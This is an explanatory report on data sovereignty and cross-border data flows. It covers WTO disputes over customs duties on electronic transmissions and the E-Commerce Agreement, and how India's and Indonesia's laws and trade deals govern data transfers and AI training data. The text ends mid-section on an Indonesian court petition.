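# Data sovereignty and cross-border data flows: do developing countries agree?

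## What is in dispute, and how it reaches AI training data

Data sovereignty is the claim of a state or community to decide who may hold data from its territory or people, and for what purpose. This data includes bank records, medical files, news articles, photographs and recorded speech. The claim became more important with cloud computing, which lets a company in one country keep its records on servers in another. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it more important still, because developers build AI models from very large collections of text, images and recordings, known as training data.

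The African Union's *Guidelines for Integrating Data Provisions in Protocols on Digital Trade* (2023) describes the state's version of the claim, that data should fall under the laws of the country that generates it. *The future of data governance for development*, written for a United Nations working group, defines sovereignty more loosely, as claims to authority over underlying interests. The looser definition is a more useful starting point because those interests differ. A treasury wants revenue, a health ministry wants patients' files kept private, and speakers of a small language may want a say in who profits from their voices.

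At the World Trade Organization (WTO), members decide for themselves whether to declare themselves developing countries, so the label covers very unequal economies. Many accounts still describe these countries as sharing one position, which is to keep data at home and resist free-flow rules written by rich countries. This supposed position combines three separate questions.

### Three questions

One dispute is whether a state may tax digital imports by charging customs duties on electronic transmissions, meaning things delivered over a network across a border. WTO members promised in 1998 not to charge such duties, but this promise, known as the moratorium, lapsed in March 2026. They never agreed whether "transmission" meant only the signal or also its content. Jose (2026) points out in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* that most of the value of a downloaded film is in the content.

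The dispute is over whether a state may stop data from leaving the country. Cross-border data flows include access from abroad as well as the sending of files. Privacy laws often set conditions for such transfers. Data localization goes further and requires companies to store or process data inside the country, with or without a ban on copies abroad.

Copyright, privacy law and contracts, much more than trade rules, determine the terms on which someone may train an AI model on the data.

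A government can be restrictive on one question and relaxed on another. In March 2026, Brazil refused a long extension of the moratorium and insisted on two years. Yet its central bank's 2021 rules let banks store and process data abroad under certain conditions.

### Degrees of localization

Under the most open policies, companies may store data wherever they like, though some governments require that authorities have access to it. Denmark used to require firms to keep accounting records in the country. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023) reports that Denmark dropped this rule in 2015 and now requires only that the authorities can access the records.

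A stricter rule requires a local copy but allows the data to be transferred abroad. This is commonly called mirroring, the term used in ICRIER's *Data Flows and Data Localisation*. Under British company law, for example, a firm may store its accounts abroad if it keeps a copy in the United Kingdom. Under conditional transfer, the data must stay in the country unless it meets conditions set out in law, as with Australia's electronic health records. The strictest form is local storage only, where the law bans transfers or leaves each one to an official's discretion. Del Giovane and colleagues classify China's rules for "important data" as local storage only, because that category of data is broad and each transfer needs a security assessment.

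One count lists 96 localization measures in 40 countries by early 2023, more than two thirds of them of the strictest kind. Outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, 91 percent of the measures were of that kind. This doesn't show that developing countries agree, because the figures count measures and a few active governments can dominate them. The non-OECD group also includes China and leaves out Chile and Mexico.

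Transfer conditions form a separate scale. The OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) distinguishes four regimes:

- no rules at all;
- open safeguards, where the company answers for what happens to the data abroad;
- pre-authorised safeguards, such as an adequacy finding, by which a public authority declares that another country protects personal data well enough;
- case-by-case permission.

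Countries with no rules on cross-border data flows are often among the least developed, and they usually lack these rules because they have no privacy law. So some of the poorest states have the world's freest data flows, though not as a deliberate policy.

### How WTO members make rules

The WTO's 166 members take decisions by consensus, which means that a decision passes if no member present formally objects (Naidu, 2026, *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*). The founding treaty allows a vote when consensus fails, but members don't use that option, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2024).

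The WTO has so many members, with such different interests, that new rules have become very hard to agree on. Some members therefore negotiate plurilateral agreements among themselves. The National Board of Trade Sweden's *Plurilateral Agreements and the future of WTO Trade Negotiations* recommends these as a complement to deals among all members, with clear terms for members that join later and technical help for poorer ones.

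A group of countries can apply such an agreement outside the WTO without anyone else's permission. Adding it to the WTO's own rules takes a consensus of the whole membership, including countries that would owe nothing under the agreement. Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* records that the parties to an agreement on investment facilitation asked in February 2024 for theirs to be added. The United Kingdom has since called for members to stop blocking that agreement and the one on e-commerce. A majority cannot change the consensus requirement on its own, because an amendment takes effect only once every member accepts it. Developing countries also disagree about the requirement. In submissions that Naidu reviewed in July 2026, India and the African Group defended it, while Argentina wanted to make objectors prove that a vital national interest was at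 stake.

### Three datasets

Suppose a foreign developer wants to train a model on a public hospital's records. Whether it can get them depends on the transfer rule. Customs duties are irrelevant because the records are leaving the hospital's country. Under the Australian law, the operator of the national health-record system may hold or process records abroad only if they contain no personal or identifying information. A developer might therefore get records with that information removed, but not patients' full files. The Canadian province of New Brunswick requires public bodies to store personal health information in Canada and allow access to it only there, with exceptions such as the patient's consent. A developer could not get around that rule by logging in from abroad.

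The developer could instead rent computers inside the country and train the model there. Localization rules permit this, though privacy law must still allow the data to be used for training. A statute written for files may leave it unclear whether the finished model can be sent abroad.

A newspaper's public website is different because its text already crosses borders whenever a reader abroad opens a page. A developer's crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, requests pages in the same way, so it would still receive the articles if a government ordered the newspaper to keep its server in the country. The relevant law is copyright, in practice often that of the country where the developer does the copying. The publisher can also post instructions for crawlers not to collect its pages or put the articles behind a paywall, and OECD/WTO note that websites increasingly restrict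 crawlers because of generative AI.

How well copyright protects a work depends on whether its owner can enforce it. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, cites the $1.5 billion settlement between the AI company Anthropic and a group of US authors in its *Input to CSTD Inter-Sessional Panel Meeting on Data Governance for Development* (2026). It argues that rightsholders in developing countries cannot easily obtain similar remedies. The comparison is imperfect because the settlement concerned pirated books, not articles on the open web, but the point about access to courts stands, since a small newspaper in Lusaka with a good legal claim would still have to find the money to sue in California.

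Suppose volunteers record themselves reading sentences in a minority language so that someone can build speech recognition for it. The community's control over the recordings depends mostly on the licence, which is chosen before recording begins. If the organisers publish the recordings under a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose, a foreign company may train a commercial product on them and owe the speakers nothing. If the licence excludes commercial use or requires payment, the company needs a separate deal. A transfer rule may also apply where the law treats a recognisable voice as personal data, but volunteers who agreed to worldwide publication have probably given the consent that such a rule would require. The South Centre favours models in which a trustee holds data for the benefit of the people it comes from, which would give the speakers someone to negotiate for them.

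A customs duty doesn't decide the outcome in any of these cases. Duties apply to imports, such as a hospital's subscription to a foreign AI model, while training data mostly leaves the country. Even if a country taxed every such subscription, its newspapers' text would still end up in the next model. The duty could even hurt domestic AI, because a local start-up that buys a speech dataset from abroad would have to pay it. Localization can hold back unreleased hospital files, but it does very little about text that is already public on the web.

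### The case for control

Law enforcement is the most concrete reason for keeping data at home. Tax inspectors, bank supervisors and police need records quickly, and a request to a company or court in another country may take months or fail. Guaranteed access can often serve the same purpose as local storage, as in Denmark. Brazil's central bank requires an agreement to exchange information with the supervisors of any country where a bank's data may be stored. But such arrangements depend on the other government's cooperation, which a state with little diplomatic weight may reasonably doubt it will get.

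The privacy argument is similar. Once data is abroad, the home regulator has trouble enforcing its rules, and a foreign government may be able to demand the data. The OECD and WTO reply that the location of data does not necessarily determine how safe it is. That is right about hackers and careless companies, but less convincing about foreign governments, whose power to demand data may well depend on where the servers are.

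The South Centre argues that providers bear the cost of collecting, labelling and hosting data, while large multinational companies capture most of the value. It wants countries to remain free to use localization to counter this and support the local economy. Jose reports a related argument about customs duties, that rich countries can fund industrial policy through subsidies, while poorer governments have little to spend and so turn to protection. Applied to data, this argument would support reserving hospital records or public archives for domestic AI firms until they can compete.

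Whether that would work depends on what else those firms lack. The South Centre itself reports that two countries hold 90 percent of the world's computing capacity built for AI. Keeping a dataset in a country will not produce a model if nobody there has the machines to train one. The dataset may still give the country leverage in negotiations with a developer that cannot find a substitute elsewhere.

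### The case for openness

Cloud providers are cheap because they spread the cost of large data centres over many customers in many countries. A localization rule forces them to build locally, offer less or leave. Del Giovane and colleagues conclude that smaller businesses suffer most. Localization can also weaken security, because providers detect attacks by comparing signs of them across borders.

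Exporters of digital services also need data to move. A 2023 study by Sun and Trefler, cited by OECD/WTO, found that adopting AI raised an app's number of foreign users tenfold, but that the effect was half as large where the users' country strongly restricted data flows. Such restrictions can hurt other developing countries as easily as American firms. ECDPM, a European think tank, makes this argument for Africa, where governments have endorsed a common vision of data sharing but some keep localization rules that limit it. It considers cross-border sharing necessary for the continent's free trade area and AI development.

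Restrictions on cross-border data flows also affect access to AI models. People mostly use large models through hosted services, which send users' questions to data centres, often abroad. A strict ban on sending health data out of the country therefore also stops a clinic from putting a patient's notes into a model hosted abroad. The clinic could instead run a downloadable model on its own computers, if it can afford the hardware.

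### What restrictions cost

OECD/WTO tried to quantify the trade-off. They first estimated statistically how exports respond to an index of restrictions on digital services, and converted the result into a trade cost for each sector. They then added a benefit, because customers may buy more from abroad if they trust that the law protects their data. They estimated this effect from a survey that asked firms how much they expected safeguards to raise their sales and costs. The survey also supplied the cost of storing data locally. These estimates went into a model of the world economy, calibrated to 2017, in which production and trade adjust to the new costs.

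| If every economy adopted this | World GDP | World exports | GDP of low-income economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer rules | −0.91% | −2.12% | up by just under 0.5% |
| Transfers with open or pre-authorised safeguards | +1.77% | +3.60% | up by more than 4% |
| Case-by-case permission for all transfers | −4.53% | −8.45% | down by about 2.5% |
| No localization | +0.18% | +0.26% | up by more than 1% |
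| A local copy, with transfers allowed | +0.04% | +0.19% | up by about 1% |

Rules with safeguards produce the best result, and scrapping the rules altogether does harm, which complicates the idea of a choice between free flow and sovereignty. A local-copy rule has almost no effect on world GDP. The effect is a loss of less than 0.1 percent in the study's summary and the tiny gain shown here in its results chapter. Banning transfers does much more damage. Combined with local storage, a ban would lower world GDP by 0.56 percent if it covered only finance, telecommunications and information technology, and by 4.63 percent if it covered the whole economy.

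Rich and poor countries also have different stakes. Without any transfer rules, high-income economies would lose about 1.5 percent of GDP and the poorest would gain slightly. If every country closed its borders to data, high-income economies would lose about 5.3 percent, roughly twice as much as low-income ones.

These figures deserve less trust than their decimals suggest. The OECD and WTO call the scenarios hypothetical and say they do not provide precise measurements. The 2022 survey had only 85 complete responses, including 25 from Japan and 9 from the United States, and large firms were heavily over-represented. About a third of respondents did not know what costs or benefits the rules would bring them. The model also assigns localization no trust benefit of its own, so the results exclude any security value a government sees in local storage.

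The model's most serious gap concerns domestic AI. It leaves out economies of scale and network effects, by which a service becomes more useful as more people join it. Both could help a protected local firm become competitive, so the results cannot show that protection would fail. With a baseline of 2017, before the boom in generative AI, the results also include no price for training data.

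## Customs duties and the e-commerce agreement at the WTO

### The moratorium from 1998 to 2024

Trade ministers adopted the moratorium on customs duties in Geneva in May 1998. It was temporary, and they had to renew it by consensus at their conferences, which take place about every two years.

The moratorium on customs duties lapsed twice in its early years, when the conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 failed over other matters. Members restored it in 2001 and 2004 without much argument. As Jose explains, companies sold few products online then, so the moratorium cost governments little revenue.

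Opposition to the moratorium grew as digital trade expanded. In 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block its renewal, and members agreed to renew it only in the last days of the conference. They also gave it an expiry date for the first time. In Abu Dhabi in early 2024 they extended it again, until the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

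The promise was also legally weak. Ministers made it in a declaration outside the WTO agreements on goods, services and intellectual property, and WTO dispute settlement covers only breaches of such agreements. A member that charged duties would have broken a political commitment, but other members could not have brought a case or retaliated on that ground alone. Still, no member charged any. Indonesia came closest in 2018, when it created a customs heading for software and other digital goods sent electronically, but it set the duty at zero and has since promised the United States to abolish the heading. Jose thinks the practical difficulty of collecting such duties probably deterred governments more than the promise did.

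### Three readings of "electronic transmission"

The 1998 declaration did not define "electronic transmissions". On the narrow reading, the moratorium covers only the signal, so a government may charge duty on the content. On an intermediate reading, it covers goods that people once bought in physical form, such as films, books, music, video games and software, but not services. Jose traces both readings to a 2020 paper by India and South Africa, which also referred to Indonesia's position. On the broad reading, the moratorium covers the signal and everything it carries. Chile, Costa Rica and Peru backed this reading in 2023, alongside the European Union, Japan and others.

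Imagine a 10 percent duty on two foreign purchases, a $10 film download and a $10 subscription to an AI model. Assume that the signal accounts for 10 cents of each price. The moratorium would have allowed these duties:

| Reading | Film download | AI subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: the signal only | $0.99 | $0.99 |
| Intermediate: goods that once had a physical form | $0 | $1.00, or $0 if it counts as software |
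| Broad: the signal and its content | $0 | $0 |

The subscription is harder to classify. Customs officials could treat it as a good, like the software shops used to sell in boxes, or as a service that a remote computer performs. The EU has long held that electronic transmissions can be services and that customs duties do not apply to services. On that view, the subscription would be duty-free even without a moratorium.

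A country would have been allowed to charge a 10 percent value-added tax (VAT) in every case, provided it taxed its own products the same way. A customs duty falls only on imports, which is why some governments want it and others object.

### Why some governments want the option

Developing countries rely more on customs duties for tax revenue than rich countries do. When viewers switch from imported discs to foreign streaming services, the government loses the duties on those discs. Defenders of the moratorium reply that VAT can raise money from the same sales, and that officials would struggle to establish what a digital product is, what it is worth, when it entered the country and where it came from.

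The best argument against permanently giving up customs duties on downloads is that governments have few other ways left to tax large digital companies. International talks on sharing out the right to tax these companies have stalled, and the United States has used or threatened trade measures against countries that tax their digital revenue. A weaker argument is that many developing countries lack strong tax systems and would prefer duties if they could collect them. Collecting a duty on downloads would require much the same sales records from foreign companies as VAT, plus proof of origin.

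Some governments also want to protect young digital firms until they can compete. The United States has replied that this can work only where the domestic or regional market is large enough to sustain those firms. Protection is therefore easier to justify for India or Brazil than for Mauritius, which is one reason to expect developing countries to disagree about it.

The third objection is about services. Under the WTO's services agreement, each member lists which markets it will open to foreign suppliers and on what terms. Many developing countries promised little access for services supplied from abroad. India, South Africa and Türkiye worry that a broad and permanent ban on duties would open these markets further than they agreed to. Supporters of a broad ban reply that sorting transmissions into goods and services is impractical and invites protectionism, but this doesn't address the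 legal concern.

### How much revenue is at stake

The best-known estimates come from Rashmi Banga, an economist at UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. In a paper, Banga and Richard Kozul-Wright estimated worldwide online imports of the relevant products at $139 billion a year and developing countries' lost revenue at $10 billion, according to *Digital trade agreement of 1998 costs India, other developing nations $10 billion* (Mathew, 2020).

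Banga (2022), in *WTO Moratorium on Customs Duties on Electronic Transmissions*, estimated a larger loss. Business Standard reports it as $56 billion over 2017–2020, an average of $14 billion a year. Indian policy papers often cite the same study for a loss of nearly $25 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with that average.

The OECD paper *Electronic transmissions and international trade* (Andrenelli and López González, 2019) concluded that the moratorium's revenue effects were likely to be relatively small and that ending it would sacrifice wider economic gains.

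Much of the difference between these results comes from the choice of duty rate. A WTO member has a "bound" rate for each product, which it has promised not to exceed, and an "applied" rate, which it charges and which is often much lower. According to India Business & Trade's *Zero tariffs on electronic transmissions = Next wave of economic imperialism?*, UNCTAD's estimate is $10 billion using average bound rates and $5.1 billion using average applied rates. The lower figure is a better guide to what governments would collect if they treated downloads like other imports, because the higher one assumes they would all raise their duties to the limit.

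The studies also measure different effects. Banga estimated the revenue that customs offices fail to collect. Andrenelli and López González also argued that domestic consumers bear most of the burden of tariffs, and that tariffs are associated with lower output and productivity. Other countries might respond with duties of their own. India Business & Trade cites a model of such reciprocal duties in which India collects $31 million and loses $1.9 billion of GDP.

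Neither side's estimates are enough to answer the revenue question for AI. Banga's 2022 estimate covers only 49 products, all of which could once be shipped physically. Jose notes that the revenue concern is mostly about money governments might one day collect on digital services, a category that would include most AI subscriptions.

### The deadlock at Yaoundé

Developing countries were already divided over the moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions before the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization* (Jose and Kaukab, 2025) names India, South Africa and Bangladesh as the most prominent members that wanted the moratorium to end on schedule. Brazil and the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group, which has 64 members at the WTO, proposed extending it until the following conference. The United States and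 a mixed group of developed and developing countries wanted to make it permanent and apply it to content.

At the conference, India and South Africa stopped insisting that the moratorium expire. *WTO & E-commerce Moratorium* (Srishti, Mukherjee and Banerjee, 2026) calls India's acceptance of an extension to 2030 a major shift that brought the country closer to its technology industry. India exported about $328 billion of digitally delivered services in 2025, more than any country except the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. It has had a surplus in this trade since 2005, so it could lose more from other countries' duties than it would gain from its own.

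The United States also shifted its position, from a permanent ban to an extension until the end of 2030, with a review after four years. Brazil and Türkiye would accept only a two-year extension. Members could not agree, and the moratorium expired under the terms they had set in Abu Dhabi. Its expiry is poor evidence that developing countries want to charge duties, since both sides in the final dispute wanted to extend it.

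### After the lapse

The two-year camp shrank in May 2026, when Türkiye told the WTO's General Council, which runs the organisation between conferences, that it would no longer block the temporary extension drafted at Yaoundé. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the council's October meeting still took no decision on the lapsed moratorium. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028, and on 30 November 2026 the Director-General said that no negotiating area had returned to substantive talks, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

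In the meantime, a coalition of 23 WTO members has pledged not to charge each other duties on electronic transmissions, including their content, from 8 May 2026. The African free trade area has a similar rule for digital products that originate in its member states.

The United States has also obtained permanent commitments in bilateral deals, including those with Cambodia and Malaysia. An analysis that Jose cites found that the United States sought digital commitments from nine trading partners under threat of higher tariffs on other trade. A signature obtained this way is weak evidence of what a government prefers. Some of these deals also lack the exceptions of ordinary trade agreements, so a government that signs may give up more than it would have under the E-Commerce Agreement.

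### Who joined the E-Commerce Agreement

The E-Commerce Agreement began as a separate project in December 2017, when 71 WTO members agreed to explore new rules for online trade. The group grew to 91. In July 2024, 82 of them endorsed a nearly final text. The nine that did not were Brazil, Colombia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Paraguay, Taiwan, Türkiye and the United States.

In February and December 2025, participants tried and failed to get the whole membership to add the agreement to the WTO's rules. On 28 March 2026, at Yaoundé, they announced that they would put it into effect among themselves while they kept trying. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) lists 40 names, including the European Union. Replacing the EU with its 27 member states gives 66 participants, or 67 if the EU is counted too, since it is also a WTO member.

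The list includes many developing countries, among them Argentina, China, Laos, Malaysia, Mongolia, Peru and the Philippines. It also includes five African states: Benin, Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, The Gambia and Mauritius. Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Nigeria took part in the negotiations but are not on the list. Chile is also missing, although it spoke in favour of the agreement at the WTO in February 2025.

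The e-commerce agreement will enter into force 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so the agreement needs 18 others. Under the interim arrangements, the parties copy the WTO's dispute rules into their own agreement and send appeals to arbitration.

### What the agreement requires

Most of the obligations concern the practical workings of online trade. The parties must recognise electronic signatures and contracts, except where their own laws provide otherwise, and act against spam and online fraud. They must also have a legal framework for protecting personal data. Developing countries can take up to five years to implement any provision, and can extend that period by two years.

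The agreement's most contested rule bans customs duties on electronic transmissions. The ban covers the content of a transmission as well as the signal, but it applies only between people or firms from participating countries and still allows internal taxes. It has no end date, and although the parties will review it in the fifth year, amending it requires a consensus among them. Critics therefore call the commitment permanent, but a party can leave the whole agreement on 60 days' notice. The agreement also preserves the parties' existing rights and obligations under WTO agreements, which partly addresses the concern about services.

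No article of the agreement requires a party to let data leave the country, and none forbids localization. Jose and Kaukab explain that the United States withdrew its proposals on data governance in October 2023, and negotiators then dropped the subject. The agreement mentions cross-border transfers only in an exception, which protects a party's privacy rules on transfers as long as its law also provides general conditions under which data can be sent. This exception limits the agreement's other rules but does not create a right to move data. The parties may return to the dropped issues in later negotiations.

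The provision most relevant to AI training covers open government data. When a government publishes data, it must try to avoid conditions that unduly restrict commercial use, including use in making new products. This could help developers who want to train models on public statistics. The provision does not require governments to publish data, and copyright and privacy law still apply.

Whether a country joins the agreement therefore does not show whether it favors free data flows or keeping data at home. China joined although it has some of the world's strictest rules on data transfers.

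### Objections to the text and objections to the procedure

In February 2025, Bangladesh, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Türkiye opposed adding the agreement to the WTO's rules. All seven are developing countries, but they opposed it for different reasons.

Brazil, Indonesia and Türkiye had taken part in the negotiations but disliked parts of the resulting agreement. Brazil thought the promises of technical help were too weak and objected to a note encouraging developing countries to give up flexibilities they did not need. Indonesia and Türkiye opposed the permanent ban on customs duties, which they saw as a large concession for little in return.

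India, Bangladesh, Pakistan and South Africa had stayed out of the agreement. India argued that it would undermine the work programme all members had approved in 1998. Bangladesh feared that deals among some members would push aside subjects that matter more to poor countries, such as agriculture. Pakistan's objection was the most clearly procedural. In July 2026 it said it had no problem with the agreement's substance, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

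Srishti and colleagues say that India stayed out of the e-commerce talks mainly because they took place outside the WTO's consensus-based framework, but also because its own rules on privacy and consumer protection were still changing. Binding commitments might have limited what it could do later.

The procedural critics also objected to the interim arrangements. The participants had asked the Director-General to act as depositary, the official who receives and records each country's acceptance, and the WTO's staff to service the agreement. India circulated a list of questions before the General Council met in July 2026. *WTO: India confronts DG & ECA participants ahead of crucial GC meet* (Kanth, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, quotes the list at length. India pointed out that the WTO's founding treaty makes the Director-General depositary of WTO agreements, and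 that members had twice failed to agree to make the e-commerce agreement a WTO agreement. It also argued that staff who serve a group of members without a mandate from all of them may be taking instructions from an outside authority, which the treaty forbids.

The WTO Secretariat replied that nothing in the treaty stops the Director-General from acting as depositary for other agreements, and that the decision followed international law and United Nations practice. India's argument about staff and money is harder to dismiss because all members share the cost of the Secretariat, though the Director-General said the resources involved were limited.

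Brazil and the United States joined those questioning the arrangements in July, while Singapore and China defended them. The American position does not fit the usual division between rich and poor countries. The United States had helped launch the talks and wants duty-free digital trade, yet it insisted that the e-commerce agreement was "not a WTO agreement". Ungphakorn (2026) reports in *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* that the United States repeated in October that the Director-General had no authority to act as depositary, and that the EU disagreed.

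### Where Indonesia stood

Commentators often group Indonesia with India and South Africa, and on customs duties this was accurate at least until recently. All three threatened to block the moratorium in 2022, and Indonesia went further than the others by creating a customs heading for digital goods.

Indonesia's record on the E-Commerce Agreement is different. Unlike India and South Africa, it took part in the negotiations. It was one of nine participants that declined to endorse the text in July 2024, citing domestic consultations. In February 2025 it opposed adding the agreement to WTO rules because of the permanent duty ban, and it was not among the participants at Yaoundé. Jose and Kaukab list India, South Africa and Türkiye, but not Indonesia, as opponents of the separate agreement on investment facilitation. Indonesia thus objected to a particular clause, and the record does not show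 a general objection to agreements among some members. The agreement has no rule on data localization, so Indonesia's objection was not a defence of that either.

### Signs of movement on plurilateral agreements

India has begun to qualify its opposition. On 16 September 2026 it circulated principles for safeguards that could allow plurilateral agreements into the WTO's rules. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether this is a real concession or an attempt to look more conciliatory. India had restated its hard line as recently as December 2025, and members would still have to turn the principles into safeguards. India is also under pressure from other developing countries, 94 of which support the investment agreement it has blocked.

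Those countries sometimes take a different position when they speak as a group. In October 2026 the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group submitted a paper that treated plurilateral agreements mainly as a risk to contain. The group said these agreements must stay within the WTO's mandate, and India has based much of its resistance on the same point. Yet *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up as it ought to be* (Ungphakorn, 2026) points out that 40 of the group's 64 members had joined the investment agreement. Those 40 include all five African states that signed up to the interim arrangements for the E-Commerce Agreement.

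## India, Indonesia and Chile: what data may leave and on what terms

The E-Commerce Agreement does not cover data flows, so a country's own laws are better evidence of what it wants. India, Indonesia and Chile all let most personal data go abroad, though on different conditions, and they differ more over AI training.

### India: a strict rule for payments, a loose one for the rest

In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, ordered payment companies to store all their payment data only in India, and gave them six months to comply. They could keep a copy abroad only for the foreign part of an international payment. The bank said it needed unfettered access to the records to supervise the companies. In 2019 it clarified that they could process a payment abroad if they brought the data back to India and deleted it abroad within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first.

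The bank enforced the order in 2021 by barring American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers, and it lifted the bans only after the companies complied.

This rule matters for AI because a model that detects card fraud learns from months of transactions, and a card network cannot keep months of domestic Indian payment records in a foreign data centre. It can train the model in India, but the order does not specify whether the trained model may leave the country.

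India treats other personal data much more loosely. A 2018 draft law would have required companies to keep a copy of all personal data in the country, but the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 dropped that requirement. Under section 16 of the act, companies may send data to any country unless the government has restricted transfers there. Adequacy systems have the opposite default, since a country must be approved before data can be sent there freely. The act leaves in place stricter rules for particular sectors, such as the central bank's.

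The rules the government issued under the act in November 2025 gave it more ways to restrict transfers abroad. It can set conditions on giving Indians' data to a foreign state or a body that state controls. It can also order "significant data fiduciaries", the companies it designates because of the amount or sensitivity of the data they handle, to keep specified data in India. Under the timetable published with the rules, the transfer provisions take effect in May 2027. India therefore allows data to leave by default, but officials can change that without going back to Parliament.

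India's trade agreements preserve its freedom to restrict data transfers. In its 2022 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, India promised only to "endeavour" to promote data flows, subject to its own laws. The agreement it signed with the United Kingdom in July 2025 contains no duty to let data leave, but it provides for consultations if India later agrees to such a duty with another country.

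### Who would pay whom under India's AI licence

The 2023 act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, so privacy law puts few limits on training a model on public posts. Copyright is the main obstacle. In December 2025 a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence in a working paper on generative AI and copyright.

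Under the proposal, developers could train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access. Owners could not refuse, but would have a right to payment. A developer would owe nothing until it earned money from the model, and would then pay a share of its worldwide revenue from the model to a new non-profit collecting body. A government-appointed committee would set the rate. The body would pass the money to organisations representing writers, musicians and other creators, which would distribute it. Creators who belonged to no such organisation could register their works to claim a share. Developers already selling models trained on copyrighted works would have to pay too.

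The committee rejected voluntary licensing because negotiating with millions of owners would be slow and would favour large publishers and large AI companies. It also rejected letting developers use any work unless its owner objected, because small creators could not easily find out who was using their work or enforce an objection.

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented. It wanted a copyright exception for text and data mining that owners could opt out of. Text and data mining is the automated analysis of large collections. Many creators also object, but because they would lose the power to refuse. A novelist who doesn't want any model trained on her books would instead be paid at a rate she did not negotiate.

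Basing the levy on worldwide revenue could also drive foreign developers out of the Indian market. If the rate were 1 percent, a developer that earned $1 billion from a model, including $50 million from India, would owe $10 million, a fifth of its Indian revenue. A levy on Indian revenue alone would avoid this problem, but it would raise little from a developer that trained on Indian works and sold mostly elsewhere.

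Dividing the money fairly would also be hard, because nobody can reliably measure how much one article contributed to a model. The collecting body would have to use a substitute, such as the number of works registered, which would reward quantity.

The working paper has no legal force, and Parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act of 1957 to create the licence. The committee wanted developers to pay for Indian text wherever they trained their models, and did not try to keep the text in India.

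### What Indonesia promised the United States

In 2018 Indonesia created a customs heading for "intangible products" and set the duty at zero. The heading raised no money, but it treated a download as an import, and the government could later raise the rate without creating a new category. Importers also had to declare these products, which could have given the government the records it needed to collect a duty.

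On 19 February 2026 Indonesia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States that would end this arrangement. The World Trade Institute in Bern has published the text as WTI's *Indonesia* (2026). Its main digital commitments are these:

| Clause | Indonesia's commitment |
|---|---|
| Article 3.2 | Ensure that data can move electronically "across trusted borders", with appropriate protection, for the conduct of business |
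| Article 3.3 | Communicate with the United States before making a digital trade agreement that jeopardizes essential US interests |
| Article 3.5 | Charge no customs duties on electronic transmissions or their content, and support a permanent moratorium at the WTO |
| Annex III, Article 3.1 | Abolish the tariff lines for intangible products and suspend import declarations for electronic transmissions |
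| Annex III, Article 3.2 | Recognise the United States as providing adequate data protection under Indonesian law |
| Annex III, Article 3.3 | Not require US platforms to support Indonesian news organisations through paid licences, user data sharing or profit-sharing |

Article 3.5 reverses Indonesia's earlier position at the WTO, but Indonesia may still charge non-discriminatory internal taxes, such as VAT, on digital products.

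The promise about news organisations is the one most relevant to AI training. Public Citizen's *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered* (2026), from an American consumer group, notes that Indonesia would have to repeal or weaken a 2024 measure that supports local publishers whose work platforms reuse. The clause might also stop Indonesia from copying part of India's proposal, depending on whether an AI developer counts as a provider of "platform services", which the clause does not define. The clause would not cover a royalty for novelists or musicians, though the United States could still argue that such a royalty discriminated against American digital services.

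### Whether the agreement is in force

The agreement takes effect 90 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. Indonesian law requires the government to submit the agreement to the House of Representatives, which decides whether it needs parliamentary approval. The law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners therefore concluded in *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates* (March 2026) that the agreement had no immediate legal effect in Indonesia.

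Ratification then had to wait for talks about American tariffs. *Tarif Resiprokal RI-AS Ditargetkan Selesai Tahun Ini, Kerja Paksa Kena 10 Persen* (Ariesta, 2026) reports that in August the coordinating economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said these issues had to be settled before the agreement could go further. In October the state news agency still called the agreement "proposed". On 1 December the trade ministry was preparing to implement it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Trade Minister Budi Santoso Meets with US Government Delegation for Trade Discussions* (2026). These reports indicate that the agreement was not yet in force at the start of December 2026.

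The tariff relief that Indonesia expected in return has become uncertain. The United States had threatened a 32 percent tariff and offered 19 percent under the agreement, but the US Supreme Court then struck down the tariffs on which the agreement was based. Washington turned to other powers, including Section 301 of its trade law, which allows tariffs against foreign practices it judges unfair. On 25 November it proposed tariffs of up to 18 percent on Indonesian goods over alleged industrial overcapacity, as Antara News' *Indonesia to pursue dialogue with US over proposed 18 percent tariff* (2026) reports, but the proposal is not final. The agreement would not prevent such a tariff even if it were in force, because Article 7.3 lets either side impose additional duties to remedy unfair trade practices.

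### Adequacy before anyone can assess it

Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 sets out three routes for sending personal data abroad. The sender must first check whether the destination protects data at least as well as Indonesia does. If it does not, the sender needs binding safeguards, such as a contract with the recipient. Without either, the sender must get the consent of the people concerned.

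A petitioner asked Indonesia's Constitutional Court to add a parliamentary check to this system. The case followed a July 2025 White House announcement of a framework for a trade agreement, in which Indonesia promised certainty about data transfers to the United States. The petitioner argued that such a promise affected national sovereignty, and that data should go to countries like the United States only under an international agreement approved by Indonesia's House of Representatives.

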